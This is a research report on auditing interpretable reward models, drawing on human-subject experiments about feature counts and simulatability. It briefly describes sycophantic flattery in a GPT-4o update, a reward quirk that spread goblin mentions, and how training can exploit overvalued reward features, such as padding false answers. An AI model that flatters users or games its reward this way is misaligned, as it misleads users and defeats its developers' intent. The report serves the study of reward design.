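# How many features of a reward model can a person audit?

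## Reward features and what it means to audit them

A reward model is a function that scores the behaviour of an AI system, such as the text a chatbot writes. Developers use the scores to train the system, making high-scoring behaviour more frequent and low-scoring behaviour rarer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The language model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. After training on many prompts, the system tends to produce whatever the reward signals rate highly.

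Some reward models are lists of measurable properties of behaviour, each with a number for how much it counts. In this report, auditing such a model means reading the list and checking it against what the developers meant to reward. How long the list can grow before a person loses track of it is an empirical question. Most of the relevant experiments used small prediction models, such as a formula for apartment prices, rather than the reward models that train chatbots.

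Mistakes in a reward have reached users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update's changes included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Another mistake took longer to trace. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality.

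### The linear reward function

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the chosen answers tend to score higher. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to link scores to choices. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often build a reward model by adding a small linear head to a language model. The head turns the network's final hidden state (the numbers it has computed by the end of the text) into a single score.

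The readable kind of reward model computes its score like this:

$$R(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The prompt is x and the answer is y. Each φᵢ(x, y) is the value of one reward feature, a measurable property of the answer, and n is the number of features. The weight wᵢ is how much one unit of feature i adds to the reward, or subtracts if the weight is negative. Without subscripts, w and φ are the full lists of weights and feature values, and the dot means "multiply them pair by pair and add up the results". *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses the same form for agents that plan, with the state of the agent's world in place of the prompt and answer.

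A linear formula can still be hard to audit if its features are complex. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) interpret each learned feature as a criterion by which people judge answers, and each weight as how much a particular person cares about it, but they add that the feature itself may be an arbitrarily complex function of the text. The linear head of an ordinary reward model also has weights, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from them because nobody can say what the numbers in the hidden state measure. A reviewer needs features whose meaning a person can state. Designers may write these by hand, learn them from data or extract them from a language model, as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes for robots.

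Suppose a user asks a factual question and includes a wrong guess. Answer A corrects the guess in 100 words. Answer B is 300 words long and agrees with the guess, and half of its claims are correct. Accuracy is the share of claims that are correct, and length is measured in hundreds of words. Politeness and agreement with the user are each 1 if present and 0 if not.

| Feature | Weight | Value in A | Adds to A | Value in B | Adds to B |
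|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Length | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Reward** | | | **2.8** | | **3.2** |

Answer B is less accurate but scores 0.4 higher overall. It loses 1.0 on accuracy and gains 0.6 on length and 0.8 on agreement, and neither gain alone would have offset the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.4 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 60% that a judge would pick B.

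Length has the smallest weight in the table, but it adds more to B's reward than politeness or agreement does because B is three units long. If the designers had measured length in single words, the weight would be 0.003 and the rewards would be the same. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change any ranking, so *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) treats only the direction of w as meaningful. However, language-model training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that scaling up the reward has the same effect as scaling down that penalty. Training with two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore produce different chatbots.

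### Three counts of features

"The number of features" can mean the features available to the model, the features with a non-zero weight, or the features active on one case, which are those with a non-zero value in that case. Suppose the software in the example also counts emoji and exclamation marks, gives both a weight of zero, and finds none in either answer. Then the model has six features available, and four of them have a non-zero weight. Three features are active on answer A and four on answer B.

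Experiments differ in which feature count they vary, so their headline numbers are hard to compare. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed every participant the same eight features of each apartment but varied whether the price model used two of them or all eight. A worksheet in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, by Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), listed five inputs, one of which had a value of −9 and a weight of zero. That input was active but contributed nothing, so the arithmetic involved four features.

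A reward model for language can have far more features than are active on any one answer. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. At most three in every 1,024 features are active on any one answer, which comes to 192 of 65,536 when the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A reviewer who worked through all 192 would have covered only one answer, and the next could activate a different set.

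The number of active features also depends on where the designers set each feature's zero. Length measured in words is always active, because no real answer has zero length. If the designers instead measured length as the difference from a hundred words, the length feature would become inactive on answer A and every reward would fall by 0.3, but no ranking would change. Counting active features makes most sense for properties that are clearly absent from most cases.

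### The reviewer's tasks

Simulation means predicting the model's output for a given input from what a person has seen of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this forward simulation and stress that the person must reproduce the model's output even when it is wrong. In the example, the reviewer sees the weights and the values for answer B and must predict 3.2, or at least that B outranks A.

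In a counterfactual task, the reviewer says how the output changes when one part of the input changes. For example, if answer B shrinks from 300 words to 100 and nothing else changes, its reward drops by 0.6, to 2.6, which puts A ahead. Doshi-Velez and Kim mainly framed the task as finding the change that would produce a desired output. In this example, B has to shrink below about 167 words for A to win. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people an edited input and asked for the new output, because such questions are easier to produce in quantity. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses that version.

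That definition depends heavily on "all else equal", a condition that can be hard to meet. An editor who shortens a real answer may also cut its courtesies or some of its correct facts, changing several features at once. Isolating the effect of one feature is even harder inside a neural network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, reports that linear attribution did not predict causal importance on two production models. The share of the score attributed to a component was a poor guide to what happened when someone altered that component.

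Error detection is noticing that the output on a particular case is wrong. Here the reviewer has to see that B should not beat A. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this, because 3.2 is larger than 2.8 and the model computed its formula correctly. The reviewer needs a standard from outside the model, which here means knowing that half of B's facts are wrong and that this matters more than its length or agreeable tone.

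Debugging then looks for the part of the model that causes the errors. One case is seldom enough to identify it. In the example, A would win if the length weight were zero (2.5 to 2.3), if the agreement weight were zero (2.8 to 2.4), or if the accuracy weight were above 2.8. The weights might also be fine, and the fact-checking software might have credited B with false claims. To choose between these diagnoses, a reviewer needs more cases, preferably pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. OpenAI traced the goblins in roughly this way, using its coding agent Codex to compare outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI had already narrowed the search by finding that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

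### Whether a feature should earn reward at all

A reviewer could do all of this without asking whether length deserves a reward. Lamparth and colleagues define that question formally. Among answers to the same prompt that match on every other feature, length is spurious if true quality does not depend on it, on average, and structurally relevant if it does. The definition relies on a true reward that nobody can observe, and they argue that preference data alone cannot fully separate the causes, because a longer answer is often better for some other reason. Reward models can also err against longer answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models sharply penalized longer answers to mathematical problems.

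Removing a suspect feature from a reward model can shift the problem to another feature. With the length weight at zero, agreement still earns 0.8, so a polite answer that sides with the user scores higher than answer A if it gets more than 60% of its facts right. Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar shift when they trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its responses grew shorter as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. These two side effects did not appear without the penalty. The experiment covered one small model and one reward model, with four random seeds for each setting, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

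A reviewer also has to consider what the list of features leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. Inspecting the existing weights would not reveal that gap. Shi and Knox therefore have designers choose the features in a separate step, before anyone fits a weight. The designers first ask why each objective matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and then pick measurable stand-ins. Comparisons between answers can only adjust the balance among features already on the list.

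People may reasonably disagree about this judgement, unlike the result of a sum. In the model of Barreto and colleagues, each person has their own weights over shared features, and someone who likes long answers might not consider B's win much of an error.

### Why success at one task does not carry over

The first apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,250 participants, who simulated the model best when it had two features and visible weights. But participants who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment.

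The evidence comparing simulation with counterfactual tasks is more limited. Slack and colleagues found that 60% of participants could run a small neural network on a worksheet, while 54% could say what it would output after a small change to the input, a rate their test could not distinguish from guessing. The worksheet had blanks to fill in for the first task but not the second, which may explain part of the drop. For logistic regression, a linear sum passed through a fixed curve, the rates were 64% and 62%. Hase and Bansal found that explanations based on similar known cases raised accuracy on the counterfactual task by 9.5 percentage points and had no detectable effect on simulation. These results come from 32 students, and their margins of error overlap.

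Even people's opinions of which explanations help them can change with the task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants either predicted an AI's verdict on the fat content of a meal or judged the meal themselves with the AI's advice. Those who predicted the verdict preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while those who judged the meals preferred a list of ingredients. Yet the second group caught more of the AI's errors when they were shown similar meals.

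Knowing a reward is also different from knowing what it will produce. Sanneman and Shah (2021) warn in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people may understand every feature and weight and still fail to work out the best plan under them. In the example, getting every fact wrong lowers the reward by 2.0 and each extra hundred words raises it by 0.3, so about 670 words of padding offset a completely false answer. A reviewer who correctly worked out the scores of a dozen ordinary answers might never think of that one, and training might well produce it.

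The number of features a person can audit therefore depends on the task. Simulating a score takes one multiplication for each active feature with a nonzero weight. Answering the counterfactual question about length requires only the length weight, however many features the model has, as long as the other features stay fixed. Detecting errors may require no weights, only close attention to the case and some knowledge of the subject. Debugging requires checking both the weight and the measurement of every weighted feature, since either may be wrong. Deciding whether each feature belongs means going through the whole list, but only once rather than for every answer, so a person might manage it even for a model with far too many features to simulate.

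## How the number of features affects prediction and error detection

The main evidence on whether a shorter feature list helps people comes from four experiments on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 3,800 participants in all. The researchers preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting data, and recruited laypeople in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

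### The apartment experiments

The apartments were on New York's Upper West Side, and a linear model predicted their selling prices. The short version of the model used two features:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The long version kept these numbers and added weights for six more features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used test apartments for which both versions then predicted the same price. Every participant could see all eight features of each apartment. Only the display of the model differed between groups, so any difference in behaviour came from that.

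In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

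The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula overpriced both because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the apartment's size. Apartment 11, the only one for which the two versions' predictions didn't match, had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000. The short version priced it at about $1.2 million and the long version at about $1.1 million. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions priced it at $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

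The first three columns below are averages over the ten ordinary apartments. Simulation error is the gap between a participant's guess and the model's prediction. Distance from the model is the gap between the participant's final estimate and the model's prediction, and estimation error is the gap between that estimate and the true selling price.

| Display | Simulation error | Distance from the model | Estimation error | Mean estimate for apartment 12 |
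|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

### Simulating and following the model

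As the researchers predicted, participants simulated the model best when they saw two features with visible weights (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The t value is the difference between groups relative to the noise in the data, and p is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the display had no effect.

Showing people the weights helped them simulate the two-feature model but not the eight-feature one. With two features, visible weights cut the average simulation error from $206,000 to $132,000. With eight features, the average error was $261,000 with visible weights and $239,000 with hidden ones. People who saw all eight weights were worse at simulation than the other three groups combined (t(994) = 7.96, p < 0.001), although the researchers only looked for this pattern after seeing the data. The likely reason is that most people can do two multiplications and a subtraction in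 their heads, but not the arithmetic for eight weights.

The researchers also expected people to follow the short visible model more closely than the long hidden one. On the ordinary apartments they found no significant difference (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Participants' estimates differed from the model's predictions by averages of $155,000 and $151,000. These figures imply a standard error of roughly $6,000, so the test would probably have detected a real gap of $20,000. Following the model more closely would have made participants' estimates more accurate, because its predictions for ordinary apartments were better than theirs.

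The group with eight visible weights also made the least accurate estimates of the selling price (t(994) = 2.68, p = 0.007). The difference was small in practice, at most $16,000 on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. Each of the four displays reduced the error by much more than that, compared with having no model.

Unfamiliar New York prices might have distorted these results, so the second experiment divided the prices by ten and recruited 750 new people. The results were similar. The average simulation error was $12,000 with two visible weights and $26,000 with eight, and the hidden-weight groups fell in between (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001 for the short visible model against the rest). People followed the short visible model no more closely than the long hidden one (p = 0.626).

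### Correcting a large mistake

In the first experiment, participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for apartment 12 than participants who couldn't (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003, where F plays the same role as t). Averaged over both feature counts, their estimate was about $1.43 million, against $1.31 million for participants with hidden weights. The second experiment gave the same result (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). Before the first experiment, the researchers had intuitively expected visible weights to help people notice when the model had gone wrong.

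Apartment 11 had a real selling price, so the researchers could also check accuracy. Participants who could see the model's weights estimated that price less accurately than those who could not (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). Participants with no model were more accurate than those with one.

The effect of the number of features was less clear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues judged that it had no strong effect on correcting mistakes, so they used only the two-feature model in their fourth experiment. However, the analysis-of-variance tables in their statistical appendix give mixed results for apartment 12, with p-values for feature count of 0.29, 0.045 and 0.001 in the first three experiments. In the first two, the average estimates suggest that people who saw eight features moved further from the wrong price than people who saw two. The tables for the third experiment give the size of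 the effect but not its direction.

The experiments therefore don't show that fewer features help people catch mistakes, and the data contain hints that they make it harder. Based on this study, a reviewer who cut a reward model from eight features to two could expect to predict its scores better, but would have no reason to expect to notice more of its errors.

Another problem is that the first three experiments measured correction as the absolute distance between the participant's estimate and the model's price. Someone who valued apartment 12 at $1.7 million therefore counted as correcting the model just as much as someone who said $1.3 million. This may be why feature count looks more important in the average estimates than in the significance tests. The fourth experiment fixed the problem by recording whether each estimate was above or below the model's price.

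### First estimates and warnings

The third experiment began as a check on whether people follow a visible model more closely. Its 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that a model existed. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a participant moved:

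$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is their revised estimate, and m is the model's prediction. Someone who adopts the prediction scores 1, and someone who moves halfway from their first estimate to the prediction scores 0.5.

The planned comparison, between the short visible model and the long hidden one, again found no significant difference (p = 0.205). However, when the appendix compares all visible displays with all hidden ones, showing the weights raised the weight of advice (p = 0.001). It averaged 0.64 for each of the visible displays, and 0.55 and 0.60 for the hidden ones. In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights made predictions slightly further from the model's on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). It is therefore safer to call the effect of visible weights on reliance small and inconsistent than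 to say there was none.

More surprisingly, people with visible weights corrected the model on the two overpriced apartments about as much as people with hidden weights did (p = 0.337 for apartment 11 and p = 0.847 for apartment 12). In the first two experiments, people with visible weights had corrected the model less.

A small pilot suggests that the timing of the first estimate matters. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction, but they had already seen the model at work on earlier apartments. Those with the short visible model made first estimates that were closer to the predictions they had not yet seen (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). They had probably learned the model's price for a bathroom and applied it themselves. A reviewer who has already studied a reward model's weights might do the same, which would make their own rating of an answer a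 weaker check on the model.

In the fourth experiment, 800 new people saw the two-feature model with visible or hidden weights and didn't have to guess its prediction. Half of them also saw a red warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms in the odd apartments, with a request to take it into account.

Without the warning, people who saw the model's weights again did worse than those who didn't. Their average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment was $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million when the weights were hidden (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001). With the warning, both averages were $1.27 million (p = 0.996). A second invented apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.1 million. For that apartment, the gap between visible and hidden weights shrank from $110,000 to $50,000 with the warning, and the remaining difference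 was not significant (p = 0.101).

### Information overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed errors. One is information overload, where people see so many numbers on the screen that they fail to notice what is odd about the apartment. The other is anchoring, where people's estimates drift towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their final estimates. When the model overpriced an apartment, people who simulated it well had guessed a high price, which gave them a high anchor. People who couldn't see the model's weights often assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor.

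Overload and anchoring together fit the order of the averages better than either does alone. Overload alone would predict the worst estimates for apartment 12 from the group with eight visible weights, since its display held the most information, but the group with two visible weights stayed closest to the wrong price. Anchoring alone would predict that groups with poor simulation make the best corrections, but the group with eight visible weights had the worst simulation on ordinary apartments and still came second in closeness to the wrong price. If both effects were at work, two visible weights gave people an accurate and therefore harmful anchor, while eight gave them a less accurate anchor but more clutter.

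The later experiments help separate the two explanations. In the third, participants saw their own first estimate instead of their guess of the model's price, and they had already looked at each apartment without distraction. Either change could have removed the penalty. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step for everyone, and the penalty still appeared when there was no warning, so anchoring on that guess can't be the only cause. The model's prediction was still on the screen and could have been an anchor, but it was the same for both groups.

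The effect of the warning is consistent with overload, because the warning directed attention to the detail that people had missed. But it does not prove overload, because the warning also told people that the detail mattered, which could lower estimates whether or not the display had overwhelmed them. Average estimates also fell in the hidden-weights groups, from $1.32 million to $1.27 million for the larger apartment and from $920,000 to $840,000 for the smaller one. The researchers did not record eye movements or spoken reasoning, so they could not observe what participants had looked at.

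They use "overload" to mean too many items competing for attention on a screen, not workload, the strain on working memory that other studies measure. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 study of breast cancer care, the display with the most complex and detailed explanation increased the mental demand on its users. That makes overload plausible, but a person can find a display mentally demanding and still notice the error.

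A third possibility is that seeing the weights makes people trust the model more. A formula that adds a round $350,000 per bathroom looks sensible, and a reader who has followed the sum may feel less need to question the total. In the first experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the model with few features and visible weights than in the one with many features and hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment did not reproduce that difference.

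Two other studies give some support to the persuasion explanation. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people one model in two logically equivalent forms, as a sum of weighted points and as a set of logical rules. People relied more on the points and made more serious errors with them. When the researchers replaced the whole-number weights with fractional ones, which made the sum look more complicated, people behaved similarly to those who saw the rules. If clutter caused the errors, the fractional weights should have made them worse.

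*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations of the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. These results are consistent with explanations making students more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong. They differ from the apartment results, where visible weights did not reliably make people follow good predictions.

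The apartment experiments are good evidence that attention to the individual case matters, but they don't show why visible weights draw attention away from it. Overload, anchoring and persuasion could all contribute.

### From apartments to reward models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested laypeople, one kind of model and one subject, in short sessions with no follow-up. They also say the design of the two models could have affected the results. The long version gave total rooms a negative weight to allow for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have taken this for a mistake. The short version ignored six facts that participants could see, which may have made it look crude. Psychologists call this kind of omission the broken-leg problem. For example, a formula that predicts cinema visits well should be overruled for someone who has just broken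 a leg, because it doesn't take the injury into account.

The experiments' measure of correction is also limited. A participant could have lowered the price of apartment 12 simply because they distrusted high numbers, without understanding why the model had overpriced it. In this report's terms, the experiments tested error detection but not debugging.

Forcing both versions to make the same predictions was a strength of the design, but developers of reward models rarely have that option, because removing features usually changes some of the scores. The researchers name language as a field where complex models tend to outperform simple ones. They left such models out because they could not have told the effect of the display from the effect of accuracy. The result on simulation therefore applies most directly to choosing between two descriptions of the same reward, and less directly to choosing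 between two different rewards.

Reviewers of reward models would also probably know more about such models than the participants did, and could spend longer on each case. But a chatbot's answer has no selling price to check its reward against, and features such as politeness are harder to measure than floor space. I expect the simulation result to carry over fairly well, since it depends on mental arithmetic.

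The result on missed errors is harder to apply to auditing reward models, because it comes from a few unusual apartments and from people who spent seconds or minutes on each.

Those odd apartments have a close parallel in training, however. A builder who earned the model's predicted price would fill small apartments with bathrooms, and a language model in training likewise drifts towards whatever its reward overvalues. The researchers saw from the weights that the formula put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they designed apartments to exploit this. Seeing the weights made participants worse at judging a single case, but it helped the researchers work out where the model would fail.

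### More than two feature counts

A comparison of two and eight features can't show whether performance declines steadily, collapses at some number or levels off. Two other studies tested more than two feature counts, but they used different tasks.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested ten feature counts, from 1 to 19, with 796 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw bar charts of the most important features in two models that predicted Airbnb prices. They then had to pick the model that would be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test listings were from New York, so the New York model was the right choice. The number of features had no detectable effect on whether participants chose correctly (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03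 to 0.06).

This flat result is weak evidence that feature count is harmless, because people could hardly do the task. They chose correctly 51% to 62% of the time with real explanations, depending on the method, and 55% of the time with charts of random numbers. If the charts carried little usable information, the number of bars could hardly have affected people's choices. Which listing people saw made more difference than almost anything else the researchers varied. Dinu and colleagues present their result as challenging the idea that being able to simulate a model makes a person better at judging it. They don't dispute the apartment findings themselves.

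Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a task closer to checking reward features. They used weighted sums of visible objects, which they call concepts, to explain a neural network that labels photographs by scene. In one example, the score for "bedroom" adds up 37 concepts, with weights from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. A readable reward model has the same linear form.

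Their 125 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, marked which concepts on a list were present in a photograph. Software added up the weights and showed the resulting scores for four possible scenes, so nobody had to do arithmetic. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw example photographs instead.

| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's output |
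|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists of concepts, people took more time overall and overlooked more of the objects in the photograph. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts but 1.4 seconds with 32. Yet their accuracy in predicting the network's output barely changed. The researchers calculated that accuracy from the boxes people ticked, and they used only photographs for which ticking the correct boxes would give the right scene, so every wrong prediction came from a mistake about what was in the picture. Longer lists probably had little effect on accuracy because many of the added concepts had small weights, and overlooking one seldom changed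 the predicted scene.

The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Accuracy had standard deviations of 22 to 27 percentage points. If these describe the spread between participants, the margin of error for a group of 25 is about ten points either way. Participants in the 32-concept group also saw five photographs instead of ten, because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

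Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a ceiling of 32 concepts, based on the decline in recognition and a separate question about preferences. Nobody tried the task with more than 32 concepts, so the ceiling doesn't mark a point where performance collapsed. For the preference question, participants saw how accurately explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network and chose the one they liked best. About 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers add that developers debugging a model might accept a longer list for accuracy.

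For reward models, the study is most useful as evidence of how well people can check whether features are present. To check that the software has measured an answer correctly, a reviewer must look for each property in the text, much as these participants looked for sofas and lamps. The participants missed more than a quarter of the objects with the shortest list and over 40% with the longest. The sparse-autoencoder reward model of Zhang and colleagues can have 192 active features on one answer, six times the proposed ceiling. No experiment here tested anything near that number, and properties of a text may be harder to spot than furniture.

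Some evidence favours shorter lists for understanding a system in general. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 25-person study by Bansal and colleagues that identified removing irrelevant features as one way to improve people's mental models of an AI system. But it also describes a 70-person study in which people with a lot of information performed no differently from people with little. Both studies are small, and neither gives a number of features at which reviewers begin to fail.

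### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No direct replication of the apartment experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered attempt to replicate a different experiment, which tested whether people accept a model more readily when they can adjust its predictions. The 280 participants used a model that predicted bicycle rentals from six features, such as temperature and time of day. Some saw a graph of how each feature affected the prediction, and others saw nothing about how the model worked.

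In Bohlen and colleagues' study, being able to adjust the predictions made people more willing to use the model. Seeing the graphs had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The graph result agrees with the planned comparisons in the apartment experiments, where showing people a simple model did not make them follow it more. Bohlen and colleagues did not vary the number of features, so their study provides no data on its effect.

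Another human experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), tested only simulation, the ability to predict the model's output, and varied how accurately the explanation described the model. More accurate explanations did not necessarily improve people's predictions. Simulation alone may therefore be an inadequate test of a feature list, because people might predict as well from a list with errors as from a correct one.

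The size of each feature may matter as much as the number. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* varied the number of highlighted features in explanations of question-answering systems from one to three. Extra features helped with predicting the system's behaviour when each was a whole sentence, but not when each was a single token (a word or part of one). Three sentences contain far more text than three tokens, so the number of features alone is a poor measure of how much a person has to read or how much they learn from the explanation.

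New human evidence on feature counts is scarce, partly because studies with people are slow and expensive to scale up. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that recent work has replaced human participants with language models that try to predict another model's output from an explanation. These models can reach the answer without using the explanation. A high score may therefore be little evidence of whether a person could use the same list of features, and it can't show how many features that person could check before starting to miss errors.

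## How the form of the model changes what people can follow

The apartment experiments varied the number of features but always used a weighted sum. A designer could instead put the same features into a flowchart, a set of if-then rules or a neural network, which would change the work of checking a case. Someone checking a flowchart follows only one path, while someone checking a weighted sum has to account for every active feature with a non-zero weight.

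### Working through three kinds of model by hand

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and gave each of them three small models to run, all of which answered yes or no. One was a decision tree, a flowchart that compares an input with a threshold at each branch until it reaches an answer. Another was logistic regression, a weighted sum followed by one conversion step. The third was a neural network, which computed several weighted sums, replaced negative totals with zero, and fed the results into further sums.

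The inputs had names like a and b and came from artificial data, so subject knowledge couldn't help participants. They saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets that laid out each multiplication and addition. One worksheet for a network with two inputs contains 18 multiplications, compared with two for logistic regression on two inputs. After finding the model's answer, participants had to say what the answer would be if one input changed. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had made a full effort to answer correctly.

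| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The researchers chose inputs for which someone guessing would be right half the time on each question, and so right on both about a quarter of the time. People did better with the tree than with logistic regression or the neural network. Logistic regression had no detectable advantage over the network on the original input, but it had one on the changed input, where people's answers about the network were no better than chance (p = 0.78).

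These percentages overstate how many participants could run each model, because a guess at a yes-or-no answer is right half the time. If everyone who couldn't run a model guessed, only about 54% of participants could run the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. This assumption is crude, because someone who slips in the arithmetic can still get the right answer. Even so, the result for logistic regression is poor, given that the formula had at most five inputs and participants had a worksheet.

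Slack and colleagues suspect that some people didn't understand the worksheets. The final step may have contributed to the confusion, since people had to raise 2.7 to a power and divide. They could have skipped it, because the answer is yes whenever the total is above zero. A linear reward has no such step, so people might find it somewhat easier to compute.

The tree's advantage also depends on the questions. Both were about a single case and a close neighbour of it, so nobody had to say what an input does in general. An input's general effect is harder to read from a tree, because the same input can appear at many branch points with different thresholds. An auditor checking whether a reward model favours long answers needs this general effect, which a weighted sum gives as a single number.

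### Counting operations

To compare different kinds of model on one scale, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. These operations included arithmetic, true-or-false checks and lookups of stored values. In a tree, each branch point takes three operations: a lookup, a check for whether the path has ended, and a comparison. The end of the path adds a final lookup and check, so an input that stops at depth d takes 3d + 2 operations.

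Their example is a tree with two inputs. The path ends at depth 5 after 17 operations when a is −80 and b is 200, but at depth 10 after 32 operations when a is −64 and b is 115. The second case takes nearly twice the work with the same tree and the same two features, so the number of features in a tree is a poor predictor of how hard a case will be.

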